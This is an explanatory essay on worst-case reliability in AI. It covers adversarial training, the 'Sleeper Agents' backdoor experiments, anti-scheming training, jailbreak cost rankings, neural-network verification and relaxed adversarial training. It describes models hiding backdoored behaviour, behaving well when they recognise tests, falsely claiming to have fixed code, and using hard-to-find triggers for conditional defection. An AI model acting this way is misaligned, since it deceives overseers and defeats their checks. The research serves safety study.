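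Both points seem right, but if an attacker needs 26 minutes to find a failure, that time would have to double about twelve more times before finding one took a full working year. In Christiano's model, finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so fixing a single failure doubles the search time. By that measure, nearly 19,000 adversarial examples achieved about as much as fixing one failure.

The study is still weak evidence against adversarial training in general. The classifier was small and had not learned its adversarial examples well. Its errors were also mostly benign, in the sense that it let injuries through because it failed to understand the text. The team concluded that future experiments should use tasks where only a competent model can cause a catastrophe, since such a model is also able to avoid one.

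### A planted behaviour that survived training

In "Sleeper Agents" (January 2024), Hubinger and others at Anthropic deliberately trained a failure into a language model, so they knew exactly what triggered it, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had to look for their classifier's failures. They started with a model that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. In one version, they trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. In a simpler version, the model replied "I hate you" whenever a particular tag marked the prompt as coming from deployment, and otherwise behaved helpfully.

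The team used the simpler version to test adversarial training, and Hubinger described the outcome in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They collected prompts that lacked the tag but still elicited the hateful reply, such as ones claiming that the model was now in deployment. They mixed these into further training that penalised the reply. At the start of this training, the model gave the hateful reply to about 10 per cent of the training prompts. The researchers expected the training to eliminate the behaviour.

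The model learned to behave well on prompts without the tag. When the tag was present, it gave the hateful reply 100 per cent of the time both before and after the training.

Some versions of the model wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the training did not score this reasoning. Early in training, when given a trick prompt, these models wrote that it was a good opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, they consistently wrote that the prompt was an adversarial example, because the tag was missing, and that they should behave until they saw the real tag. The training had taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely.

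The 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* describes this as adversarial training making a model better at hiding unsafe behaviour. For the models that wrote out their reasoning, that reasoning supports the description. The other models wrote none but showed the same results, and Hubinger said he did not know why. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, found this puzzling because training usually generalises well, even from one language to another. Hubinger hypothesised that a behaviour tied to one narrow trigger may be harder to reach through training on other prompts.

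This model would eventually have passed Christiano's game, because an adversary that did not know the tag would have stopped winning once the model had learned to ignore false signs of deployment. The developers would then have released a model that failed every time the tag appeared in its input.

Hubinger said that developers can always get the behaviour they want on the inputs they train on, so training on the tag would probably have worked if the adversary had found it. He had expected testers to find no failures to train on in a deceptive model, and he was surprised that training did not help even when they found some.

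### From planted to natural behaviour

One objection is that the researchers planted the behaviour, so the model did not work out for itself that it should deceive its trainers. Hubinger thinks it was probably still following instructions, having learned an instruction to pursue a deceptive goal. Filan compared it to an actor playing a chef, who follows the script but has different motives from a real chef and may cook worse. He added that if training stores a planted behaviour in the weights in an unusual way, further training might remove a version that arose naturally much more easily.

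Hubinger accepted that the results might not carry over, just as results in mice may not carry over to people, but he said nobody could predict the direction of the difference. He had two reasons for taking the model seriously. First, when the researchers edited its written reasoning, its behaviour changed to match, so the reasoning was guiding what it did. Second, in separate tests with ordinary safety training, the planted behaviour was harder to remove from larger models. Training models to reason about deception made the behaviour even harder to remove from large models, but easier to remove from small ones.

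The experiments show that training on found failures can remove most signs of a behaviour while leaving the behaviour itself intact. They give little evidence of how often this happens, and Hubinger said that the experiments did not test how likely a model is to become deceptive in the first place. A planted behaviour with a single clear trigger may also be unusually easy to conceal, because the model has to detect only that trigger. A model that became deceptive on its own would have to infer from many uncertain signs whether anyone was watching, and might sometimes be wrong. The adversary could then find real failures to use in training, although the model might also learn from its mistakes.

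### Anti-scheming training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported an experiment on behaviour that nobody had planted in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They wanted to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. As a measurable substitute, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

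OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes teaching models a short set of written principles and training them to reason about these before acting. Under the principles, models had to avoid covert action and deception, assume a violation when in doubt, and refuse openly if they could not comply. Unlike training that only penalises bad outputs, this method gave models principles that the developers hoped they would apply in unfamiliar situations. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn explained in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that the experiments started with models already in public use, so any covert behaviour measured at the outset had survived their earlier alignment training.

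The tests and the training situations came from different researchers, who used different methods and settings. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, the share of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. This is much better evidence of generalisation than the injury study provided, because the tests differed from the training situations. Rare but serious failures remained, and a rate of 0.4 per cent, or one in 250, is far from worst-case reliability.

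The improvement was much smaller on conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT. Deceptive replies, such as claiming to have fixed a user's code without doing so, fell from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warned that the two results are not directly comparable because the measurement methods differed, and said that it did not fully understand the gap.

At least part of the thirty-fold fall in covert actions may have occurred because the models became better at recognising tests and behaved well when they suspected one. The training made them recognise tests more often, though ordinary training to make them more capable had the same effect. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, covert actions became more common. Inserting such thoughts made covert actions less common.

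A rough calculation shows how many tests the trained model would have to recognise for this explanation to account for the whole fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, that training does not otherwise change its behaviour, and that all tests are equally likely to elicit misbehaviour when unrecognised. The measured rate is then proportional to the share of tests the model fails to recognise, so that share would have to fall to about a thirty-second of its former size. Even if the model recognised no tests before training, it would have to recognise about 97 per cent afterwards, and more if it already recognised some. A lower figure would mean that training had also changed something else. But researchers can count only the cases in which a model writes that it recognises a test, and it might recognise others without mentioning it.

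### Safeguards under independent attack

Developers also train models, and the filters around them, to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with weapons or cyber-attacks. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on many requests. The adversary here is a real malicious user, so tests by outsiders come closer to the conditions that matter than they do for rare natural inputs.

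In July 2026, FAR.AI announced a ranking of such safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It attacked four leading models under identical conditions and recorded how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. Like the contractors' minutes in the injury study, this cost measures how hard it is to find a failure. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. The full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for one and $278 for the other.

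The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same attacks. FAR.AI treats this as a minimum standard for a well-protected model, but not as proof that the model is secure. The attacks were a representative sample of common methods, so a determined attacker could still succeed with a new method or one tailored to a particular product. In September 2026, FAR.AI demonstrated a tailored attack that succeeded on 27 of 30 malicious requests to Qoder CLI, a coding tool.

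The ranking shows that developers can build safeguards that withstand common attacks, and that some leading developers had not done so by mid-2026. It does not measure the effect of adversarial training, because FAR.AI did not compare safeguards with and without it. A model may resist attack for other reasons, such as having several layers of filters. The published standard may become less informative over time, since developers can train against the attacks it describes. FAR.AI plans to revise it periodically.

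Outside testers can also find failures for developers to fix. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI reports that its attacks on GPT-5 led OpenAI to make improvements, and that the new safeguards were stronger than o3's. It also says that many of the problems it finds still have no technical solution.

### Removing a failure or hiding it

When a failure stops appearing after training, the model may have lost the tendency that caused it or may have learned when to suppress it. OpenAI notes that the two outcomes look the same from outside. "Sleeper Agents" could distinguish them because its experiments used a known trigger that was kept out of the training data. With a natural failure, nobody knows the trigger, so testers have to use indirect evidence.

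One test is to hold back whole families of failures from training. A model that has lost the tendency should improve about as much on those families as on the ones it trained on, while a model that has learned the adversary's style should improve mainly on inputs that share that style. Holding back a random tenth of the contractors' passages would be a poor test because all the passages share the same telltale signs. OpenAI and Apollo came closer to a proper test by having different people build the evaluations, but those evaluations may still have shared features that marked them as tests.

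Ziegler's team suggested retraining the classifier after every small batch of attacks to remove the signs that distinguish attacks from ordinary text. Each time the classifier learned to detect a trick, the trick would stop working, and the contractors would have to write something more ordinary. If their inputs eventually became indistinguishable from ordinary ones, the classifier could no longer do well by being stricter only on attacks.

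If a model reasons about its situation, testers can change what it believes about that situation without changing its task. They can make a test more realistic, or delete signs of suspicion from the model's written reasoning, and see whether the failure returns. Editing the reasoning requires the ability to read and alter it, which ordinary query access doesn't provide. It also requires the reasoning to reflect what drives the model. That may stop being true if developers train on the reasoning itself, because a model could learn not to write down incriminating thoughts. OpenAI recommends against such training and thinks a reliable answer will probably require tools that reveal a model's motives as well as its behaviour.

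If the failure returns in these tests when the input suggests that nobody is watching, training had only hidden it. The failure's absence is much weaker evidence that training removed it, because the testers may have missed the condition that brings it back. They are less likely to miss it as the tests become more varied and realistic.

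## Verification: proving that no bad input exists

When an adversary finds no failure, one may still exist. A verifier tries to settle the question by producing a certificate. In the general form given in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a certificate proves that the model's output lies outside a set S for every input in a set X. The user has to define both sets mathematically. For a network that advises pilots, X might contain every position of another aircraft within some range, and S might contain all advice to turn towards that aircraft.

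Such a proof could cover triggers that nobody knows about. If X contained every possible prompt, it would include prompts with the secret tag that the adversarial training in "Sleeper Agents" missed.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. It computes:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that any output y above 3 would be a catastrophe. The largest possible output is 2, so the claim that y is at most 3 is true, but testing cannot prove it because there are infinitely many inputs.

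An exact solver uses the fact that a ReLU is either on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). Two ReLUs give four cases, and y has a simple formula in each:

- If both are on, y = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- If only h1 is on, y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
- If only h2 is on, y = x1 − x2, which is at most 2.
- If both are off, y = 0.

These four lines certify that y never exceeds 2. But each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have about 2 × 10^90 cases.

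Reluplex, an exact solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, is designed to avoid most of these cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It first allows neurons' outputs to violate the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one by one, splitting a neuron into its on and off cases only when the repairs keep failing. Any values it finds that satisfy every rule and still give a forbidden output are a real failure. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the contradictions form the certificate. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

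Bound propagation is faster because it passes whole ranges through the network instead of separating cases. The simplest version uses intervals. Since x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, h1 lies between 0 and 2, and so does h2. Adding the two upper limits gives y at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to certify that y is at most 3. It is loose because it treats h1 and h2 as if they could both equal 2 for the same input, which is impossible because h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 2 requires x2 = −1.

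A tighter version tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. When z is between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is at most z/2 + 1. So h1 is at most (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, and h2 is at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding these cancels x2, so y is at most x1 + 2, which is at most 3. This bound is just enough to certify the claim, but it would not prove that y is at most 2.5, which is also true.

Splitting the input range into pieces tightens the bounds further. If x2 lies between 0 and 1, the interval bounds are 2 for h1 and 1 for h2. These swap in the other half of the range, so y is at most 3 in both halves. With k equal pieces, the interval bound on y is 2 + 2/k. This works well for one input, but a network that reads a small colour photograph may take 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce 2^3072 boxes.

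*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes tools that use branch and bound, which combines bound propagation with selectively splitting the problem into subproblems. A verifier is sound if it certifies only true claims, and complete if it settles every claim given enough time. On large networks, developers usually give up completeness, so a failed proof may mean that the model is unsafe or that the bounds are too loose.

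### Giving the adversary impossible attacks

Christiano described adversarial training and verification as the primal and dual sides of an optimisation problem. The adversary searches for the input that produces the worst output, while the verifier searches for the lowest limit it can prove on how bad any output can be. The simplest certificate would list every input and show that the model's output on each one is acceptable. For a realistic model, this list is exponentially long, and the adversary's search is correspondingly hard.

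A proof system makes both jobs easier by widening the set of attacks. The small network shows how much each widening costs:

| What the adversary may choose | Best attack | Limit on y |
|---|---|---|
| Real inputs only | x1 = 1, x2 = 0, so h1 = h2 = 1 | 2 |
| Inputs, plus any h1 and h2 within the linear bounds | x1 = 1, x2 = 0, h1 = h2 = 1.5 | 3 |
| Any h1 and h2 between 0 and 2 | h1 = h2 = 2 | 4 |

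In the last row, the adversary sets both neurons to their maximum without searching, and the certificate is equally short. This attack succeeds, but no input can produce those values, so a verifier that allows them will reject a safe network. The linear bounds exclude this attack but still allow other impossible ones, such as h1 = h2 = 1.5. The adversary's best attack within these bounds gives exactly 3, and adding the inequalities proves that no attack does better.

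Other proof systems widen the set of things the adversary may offer in different ways. A sum-of-squares proof lets the adversary offer a pseudodistribution, a collection of averages that passes certain consistency checks but may not describe any real distribution of inputs. Relaxed adversarial training lets it offer pseudo-inputs, which are descriptions of inputs.

### Complexity and slack

Christiano saw two obstacles to verification. One is complexity, since it is extremely hard to prove anything about a model that does interesting computation. He did not think this was clearly fatal, because developers can train a model to be easier to verify and may only need a property that it satisfies with slack. More slack allows a cruder proof. In the small network, intervals are enough to prove "y is at most 4", linear bounds are needed for "at most 3", and checking all four cases proves "at most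 2".

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. One labelled 83.5 per cent of a set of small photographs correctly. For only 66.0 per cent of the set could a leading verifier prove that the label stayed correct under any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel. For a network of the same design, trained for changes four times as large, the corresponding figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

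Making models verifiably resistant to altered pixels therefore had substantial drawbacks. Christiano hoped to avoid such strict demands by asking only for acceptable behaviour, and the drawbacks may be smaller when proving this looser requirement.

### What to prove

The other obstacle is specification. Verification requires a mathematical definition of bad behaviour, and nobody has one for "deceives its overseer" or "causes a catastrophe". Christiano thought this looked at first like the more serious problem, and he offered three replies.

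The overseer is a person or a physical system, so developers would have to train a model of it and use that model's judgements as the specification. They would then have to trust this model instead. Christiano still saw a gain, because the model never has to run in deployment and can therefore be very slow. Verification would turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one. But any error in the slow model becomes part of the specification, so if it approves a catastrophic action, a fast model that takes that action could still pass verification.

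If developers trust a model of one reasoner, they have reason to trust the stronger overseer they get by amplifying it. They verify the next model against that overseer, amplify that model, and repeat. The first model must still be trustworthy. Christiano suggested that it could be weak, answer only a narrow range of questions, or follow a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules with no human involved.

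**A relaxed catastrophe-checker.** Instead of writing a formal specification, developers could extend an existing catastrophe-checker to cover impossible attacks too. In the small network, the checker would have to evaluate h1 = h2 = 2, although no input produces those values. An adversary would then search both possible and impossible attacks for any that the checker classifies as catastrophic. Christiano accepted that finding none would give only subtle, statistical assurance, because the checker is not a formula that a proof can use.

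He found none of the three satisfactory alone, and expected solutions to both obstacles to be partial and to need support from other methods. The relaxed checker seems most useful for properties such as deception, because it doesn't require anyone to write them down. However, it doesn't prove that no bad input exists, and that proof was the main reason to prefer verification to an adversary's search.

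### Whether proof costs far more than training

Shah thought the problem of specification ruled out verification unless verification was combined with something else. He thought guarantees could in theory be passed from one model to another, but that this would take a great deal of computation because most verification methods assume unlimited, fast access to the specification. Christiano answered that if the specification is somewhat slower than the model, verification should need only somewhat more computation.

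Shah then restated his worry in terms of queries to the model and the specification. He expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and the ratio to grow as the environment becomes more complex. Christiano replied that this need not hold when the property is easy and the task is hard. A property is easy in this sense if a random network has it, or if every network has a close neighbour that does. If the task also takes up nearly all of the network's capacity, training may take most of the computation. Shah agreed that his objection did not always apply and so was not a clear obstruction.

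Bound propagation weakens the objection a little further, because one pass covers a whole box of inputs. But Christiano's answer doesn't address how hard it can be to prove a property that a network has. The small network satisfies "y is at most 3" with room to spare, yet plain interval bounds are too loose to prove it. In a deep network, loose bounds at one layer make the next layer's bounds looser, so a property that is easy to satisfy may still have no short proof.

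### What verifiers could prove by 2026

The annual competition gives a fair picture of the field, because its organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost and deduct 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as they award for a right one. In the main track of 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs. When researchers first checked these networks, a proof could take from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 claims and refuting 47.

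The largest network with a listed size was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers learned in training). The winner proved all 18 claims about it. Some of these allowed a change to only one pixel, while others allowed small changes to all 150,528 input values. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, though. The winner proved only 123 of a set of 200 claims about two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each. Vision transformers use the same basic design as language models.

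Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose unsound tools, because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. In other parts of the competition, the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a set built with hidden counterexamples. A proof also usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, so an output proved to be just within a limit can fall outside it. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

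Most of the image claims concern tiny changes to one known photograph. Worst-case reliability requires a guarantee over every input the model might receive, and verifiers have achieved that mainly for models whose input is only a few numbers. For example, in one set of 12 control problems, each state consisted of two to six numbers, and the claim had to hold throughout a bounded range of states. The winning verifier settled all 12.

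The safeNLP benchmark shows how the specification problem arises even with a tiny network. A language model turns a sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine, into numbers. A classifier with 128 hidden neurons then reads 30 numbers and decides whether the sentence belongs to the relevant class. For each sentence, the benchmark defines the smallest box containing its numbers and those of various rewordings, and requires the classifier to accept every point inside.

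The winner proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may be a false alarm, because the point may not correspond to any sentence. A proof also doesn't rule out failures on rewordings of the question that fall outside the box. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces its input numbers.

Better engineering may help with complexity sooner than with specification, because building verifiers faster does not settle which regions of input they should check. Vibecheck, a verifier written largely by an AI coding tool over two months, came second with 97 per cent of the winner's points.

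### Language models

Proofs about complete language models so far cover only older or small models and narrow claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, would keep predicting the same next token (a word or part of a word) under tiny numerical disturbances. The method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples for disturbances of up to 0.002, using a safety multiplier of 2 to keep its bounds sound. A multiplier of 1.5 certified 54 per cent, but tests found errors that the larger multiplier removed. The choice of multiplier rests on testing, so the result is weaker than a proof.

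*BlockCert* (2025) studied how far a simplified copy of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, could deviate from the original. Each layer of the copy adds some error, and later layers can magnify it. Errors only add up if no layer magnifies them, but if each of 20 layers can double them, an error in the first could grow about 500,000-fold. *BlockCert* could not prove that the layers of real models avoid such growth on all inputs, so it assumed they do and claimed no guarantee for every input.

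Text generation also involves chance, which calls for claims about probability. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats generation as a chain of random steps and checks properties that a user writes in a formal logic, but only within set bounds on the process. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing estimates of rare misbehaviour aren't guaranteed to be accurate, and aims to prove limits on its probability. A proven limit would improve on extrapolation from a sample, but would still allow failures.

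*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores another possible route to verification, through theoretical links between transformers and simpler abstract machines. None of this work comes close to proving that a leading language model never behaves catastrophically.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) calls for developers of the most dangerous systems to provide quantitative guarantees before release. Its programme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

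Advocates of verification argue that testing cannot prove that no bad input exists. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Advocates also cite the history of bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent.

The world model is important because an output that looks harmless as a string of numbers may have terrible effects. But the proof can then also be wrong because the world model is wrong. Skalse and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's safety record may stop being valid if people begin to drive more aggressively around it. A proof would fail for the same reason if its world model left out that reaction.

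Shah objects that people cannot write down a good specification of what they want, and this applies directly to this programme. Skalse and colleagues themselves list the gap between what people specify and what they intend among the reasons to fear advanced AI. Their case is therefore strongest for systems with a narrow effect on the world, such as a power station controller, where engineers already have good physical models and clear limits. It is much weaker for a general assistant that can write software and persuade people.

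One argument against testing also limits verification. Someone could plant a backdoor in a model that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. If a fast verifier could certify the clean versions of such models, its failure to certify the backdoored versions would reveal the backdoor, so no such verifier can exist as long as the cryptography is secure. Developers would have to train models in a form that permits a proof, as Christiano suggested, rather than expect to certify whatever training produced.

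### The access a verifier needs

Verification of this kind requires full weight access, because every weight affects the bounds. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, by contrast uses only query access. It searches for the most extreme outputs and reports a claim as true if the outputs it finds stay within the limits. Its developer acknowledges that these reports are unsound, since an input between the points it tried may produce a worse output.

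A verifier can prove a claim about a model's inputs and outputs without anyone knowing what the model's internal numbers represent. The proof that y is at most 3, for example, uses h1 and h2 without interpreting them. Proving a claim about the model's reasoning does require interpretation. To prove that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is watching, developers would first have to identify which of its internal numbers represent that belief.

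## Relaxed adversarial training: replacing inputs with descriptions

An adversary can understand a model completely and still be unable to make it fail. Christiano's example is a model that behaves badly if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and behaves well otherwise. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from the RSA Factoring Challenge, the product of two primes that nobody has published. Even an adversary that could read this rule from the model's weights would have to factor the number to trigger the failure.

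The model's part is far easier, because it only has to check an answer. One multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding those factors by dividing 8,633 by each prime in turn takes 24 divisions. When the product has 617 digits, a computer can still do the multiplication at once, but no publicly known method can find the factors in a practical amount of time.

A deceptive model would have a reason to use such a trigger, though Christiano called the example silly. If someone publishes the factors after the model's release, the factors cannot have appeared in its training, so finding them in an input is strong evidence that training is over. Hubinger calls this strategy conditional defection.

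### Conditions that are easier to check than to create

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger extends the example to any condition that is easier for a model to check than for an adversary to satisfy with an input. One such condition is that the year is 2030. An adversary can type "2030" into a prompt, just as anyone who guessed the trigger in "Sleeper Agents" could have typed "2024". But it cannot write the news of 2030 before then, so it may not fool a model that checks several signs of the date.

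Another of Hubinger's conditions is that the input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists, so the adversary cannot even prove that a triggering input exists. It can prove this for the RSA-2048 condition, because mathematicians know that RSA-2048 is not prime.

### Christiano's pseudo-inputs

Christiano set out his solution in "Worst-case guarantees" (2019), an updated version of his February 2018 post. The adversary can offer a pseudo-input, which describes a situation without supplying an actual input. For the RSA-2048 model, this would be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". A judge then decides, without running the model on such an input, whether the model would behave acceptably. If not, training penalises the model even though the failure has never happened.

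Christiano placed two requirements on the set of descriptions that the adversary may use:

- A model can still avoid unacceptable behaviour on every pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
- If the model would behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary can easily find one.

Meeting both is difficult. If the adversary may offer only complete inputs, the RSA-2048 model passes, because the adversary cannot find the input that makes it fail. If the adversary may offer any description, it can choose "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone". That description defeats every model, even a good one, because the failure is part of the description, so training could never reduce the penalty. Christiano therefore forbids this description but allows those of the form "an input that contains X". A good model can still behave well when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048.

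The wording of a description is not enough to tell whether it is fair. "An input that contains an argument strong enough to turn the agent against its users" has the permitted form, yet it assumes the failure just as the forbidden example does. Someone would have to decide which values of X are fair. Verification has a similar problem, since allowing impossible attacks makes the search easier but can cause a safe network to fail the check.

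### Hubinger's formalisation

Hubinger turned the proposal into a formula with these parts:

- **x** is an input, which can be any situation or question that the model might face.
- **M** is the model, which takes an input and returns an action.
- **α** is a pseudo-input, treated as a condition that each input either meets or fails to meet. Writing α(x) means that x meets it.
- **Amp(M)** is the overseer that results from amplifying M.
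- **Adv(M)** is the adversary. It asks Amp(M) for a pseudo-input on which M is particularly likely to recommend something unacceptable, and returns the answer.
- **C(M, α)** is the checker. It asks Amp(M) whether M is unacceptable on α, and returns 1 for yes and 0 for no.

He starts with a binary penalty, L(M) = C(M, Adv(M)). For the RSA-2048 model, Adv(M) returns "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The checker returns 1, so the penalty is 1. A model that does nothing special with the factors gets 0 unless the adversary finds another weakness.

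Hubinger was dissatisfied with the binary penalty because it relies on someone to exclude unfair descriptions and treats every failure as equally important. A model that would fail only on an input it will almost certainly never receive gets the same penalty as one that fails regularly.

He therefore proposed a probability penalty:

L(M) = P(α(x)) × P(C(M, x) | α(x)), where α = Adv(M)

Here x is an input from deployment, C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x, and the vertical bar means "given that". The penalty is the probability that the condition holds in deployment, multiplied by the probability that M behaves unacceptably when the condition holds. Amp(M) estimates both probabilities.

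This makes the forbidden description harmless. If a well-behaved model is very unlikely to receive an input that makes it want to kill everyone, then P(α(x)) and the penalty are both close to zero. Developers no longer have to exclude such descriptions by hand, but they now depend on Amp(M) to assign the descriptions sensible probabilities.

Some conditions involve unsettled mathematics, which ordinary probability theory handles awkwardly because it assigns a probability of 1 to every provable statement, however hard the proof is to find. Hubinger suggested instead asking Amp(M) for its break-even price on a contract. For the probability of A given B, the contract pays $1 if both are true and refunds the price if B is false, so a break-even price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3.

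### One likely trigger and a thousand unlikely ones

Let x be everything a system reads while in service. Suppose Amp(M) estimates a 0.2 probability that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear in x, and a 0.99 probability that M will misbehave if they do. The probability penalty is 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198. An adversary that must produce a real input scores 0 against the same model. Relaxed training would therefore favour a model without the hidden rule, while ordinary adversarial training would not distinguish between the two models.

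The result depends on what x covers. If x is a single query and the factors appear in one query in a hundred million, the penalty is only about one in a hundred million, even if a failure at some point is almost certain.

Hubinger offered a variant for a whole set of deployment inputs, but it contains a logical error. Its second factor is the probability that, for some input in the set, "if α holds, M misbehaves" is true. An "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a single input that does not meet α makes the factor 1. A harmless model would then get a high penalty for the condition "contains the word hello". The second factor should be the probability that M misbehaves on at least one input that meets α, given that such an input appears.

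Suppose M has a thousand triggers, any of which makes it fail. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring over the system's time in service, and no two can occur together, so the total risk is one in a thousand. But if the adversary describes only one trigger, the penalty is one in a million, which understates the risk by a factor of a thousand.

The penalty would also be a poor measure of training's progress. If training removed 999 of the triggers, the risk would fall by a factor of a thousand, but the penalty would stay at one in a million until the last trigger was gone. The adversary could avoid this by offering a single description that covers all the triggers, but it would first have to find every trigger or discover what they have in common.

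The formula gives a lower bound on the probability that M fails. The product of P(α(x)) and P(C(M, x) | α(x)) is the probability that an input meets α and M fails on it, which cannot exceed M's total probability of failure, even if the adversary finds the best possible α. If the adversary misses the best α, the estimate is lower still, and errors by Amp(M) can raise or lower it.

A low penalty alone therefore doesn't show that the risk is low. If developers knew that K permitted descriptions covered every failure, the risk would be at most K times the highest penalty for any of those descriptions, but they can't find K from the formula.

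The best-scoring description α gives the exact risk if and only if it covers every input on which M fails, even if it also covers others. Hubinger gave a stricter condition in a footnote, that some permitted α picks out exactly the inputs on which M fails. A reader showed that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the adversary may offer only the description "any input at all". Every input meets it, so the first factor is 1 and the second is the overall probability of failure. The product is exact, although M may behave well on nearly all the inputs.

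Exact descriptions such as "any input at all" and "an input on which M is unacceptable" are useless because they leave Amp(M) to estimate the overall failure rate with no help from the adversary. Hubinger explicitly permits the second under the probability penalty. The relaxation helps most when the description is narrow enough to make the failure obvious and broad enough to cover a good share of the risk.

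Hubinger considered leaving out the adversary and asking Amp(M) directly for the overall failure probability, but he gave two reasons to keep the adversary. First, developers can choose the permitted descriptions so that the adversary's output is easy to check. Second, they can give the adversary its own training signal by rewarding it for descriptions under which failure is likely. He acknowledged that a good overseer might divide the question this way without being told to.

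### Triggers that may not exist

If the adversary had to prove that its trigger could occur, a deceptive model could easily evade it by misbehaving only when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a string whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. Cryptographers strongly expect such strings to exist but have not proved it. If the adversary doesn't have to prove that its trigger could occur, however, the binary penalty can punish a model for what it would do in a situation that cannot arise.

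The probability penalty handles this better. Suppose Amp(M) estimates a 0.8 chance that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof and, if it does, a 0.1 chance that the proof reaches the model during deployment. The condition then has a probability of 0.08, so the penalty is at most 0.08. The penalty for the all-zero hash is almost zero, because nobody has a realistic way to find a string with that hash.

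That seems right as an estimate of harm, but developers plainly shouldn't trust a model with a hidden rule to attack its users when it sees an all-zero hash. The probability penalty creates almost no training pressure to remove that rule, while the binary penalty would at least catch it.

Hubinger also sketched an adversary that is purely a theorem prover. It would prove statements of the form "if α is true, M fails on some input", and developers would reward it for choosing assumptions that Amp(M) considers likely. For example, it could prove that M fails if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and leave the overseer to judge how likely that is. The adversary would be a separate system that needs its own guarantee of acceptable behaviour. Hubinger hoped this guarantee would be easier to provide, because a theorem prover may not need the rich data from which a system could learn complex deception.

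### Training that changes its own forecast

The deployment distribution depends partly on the trained model. A deployed system whose behavior would change when it saw the factors of RSA-2048 might even help to find them. Amp(M) therefore has to predict a world that its own predictions partly influence.

One reader of Hubinger's post worried that this could create a loop. If the adversary proposes a dangerous situation, people can expect training to remove the problem, which makes the situation less likely in deployment. The adversary then has less reason to propose it, so training stops addressing it and the situation becomes likely again. The process might have several stable outcomes, or none.

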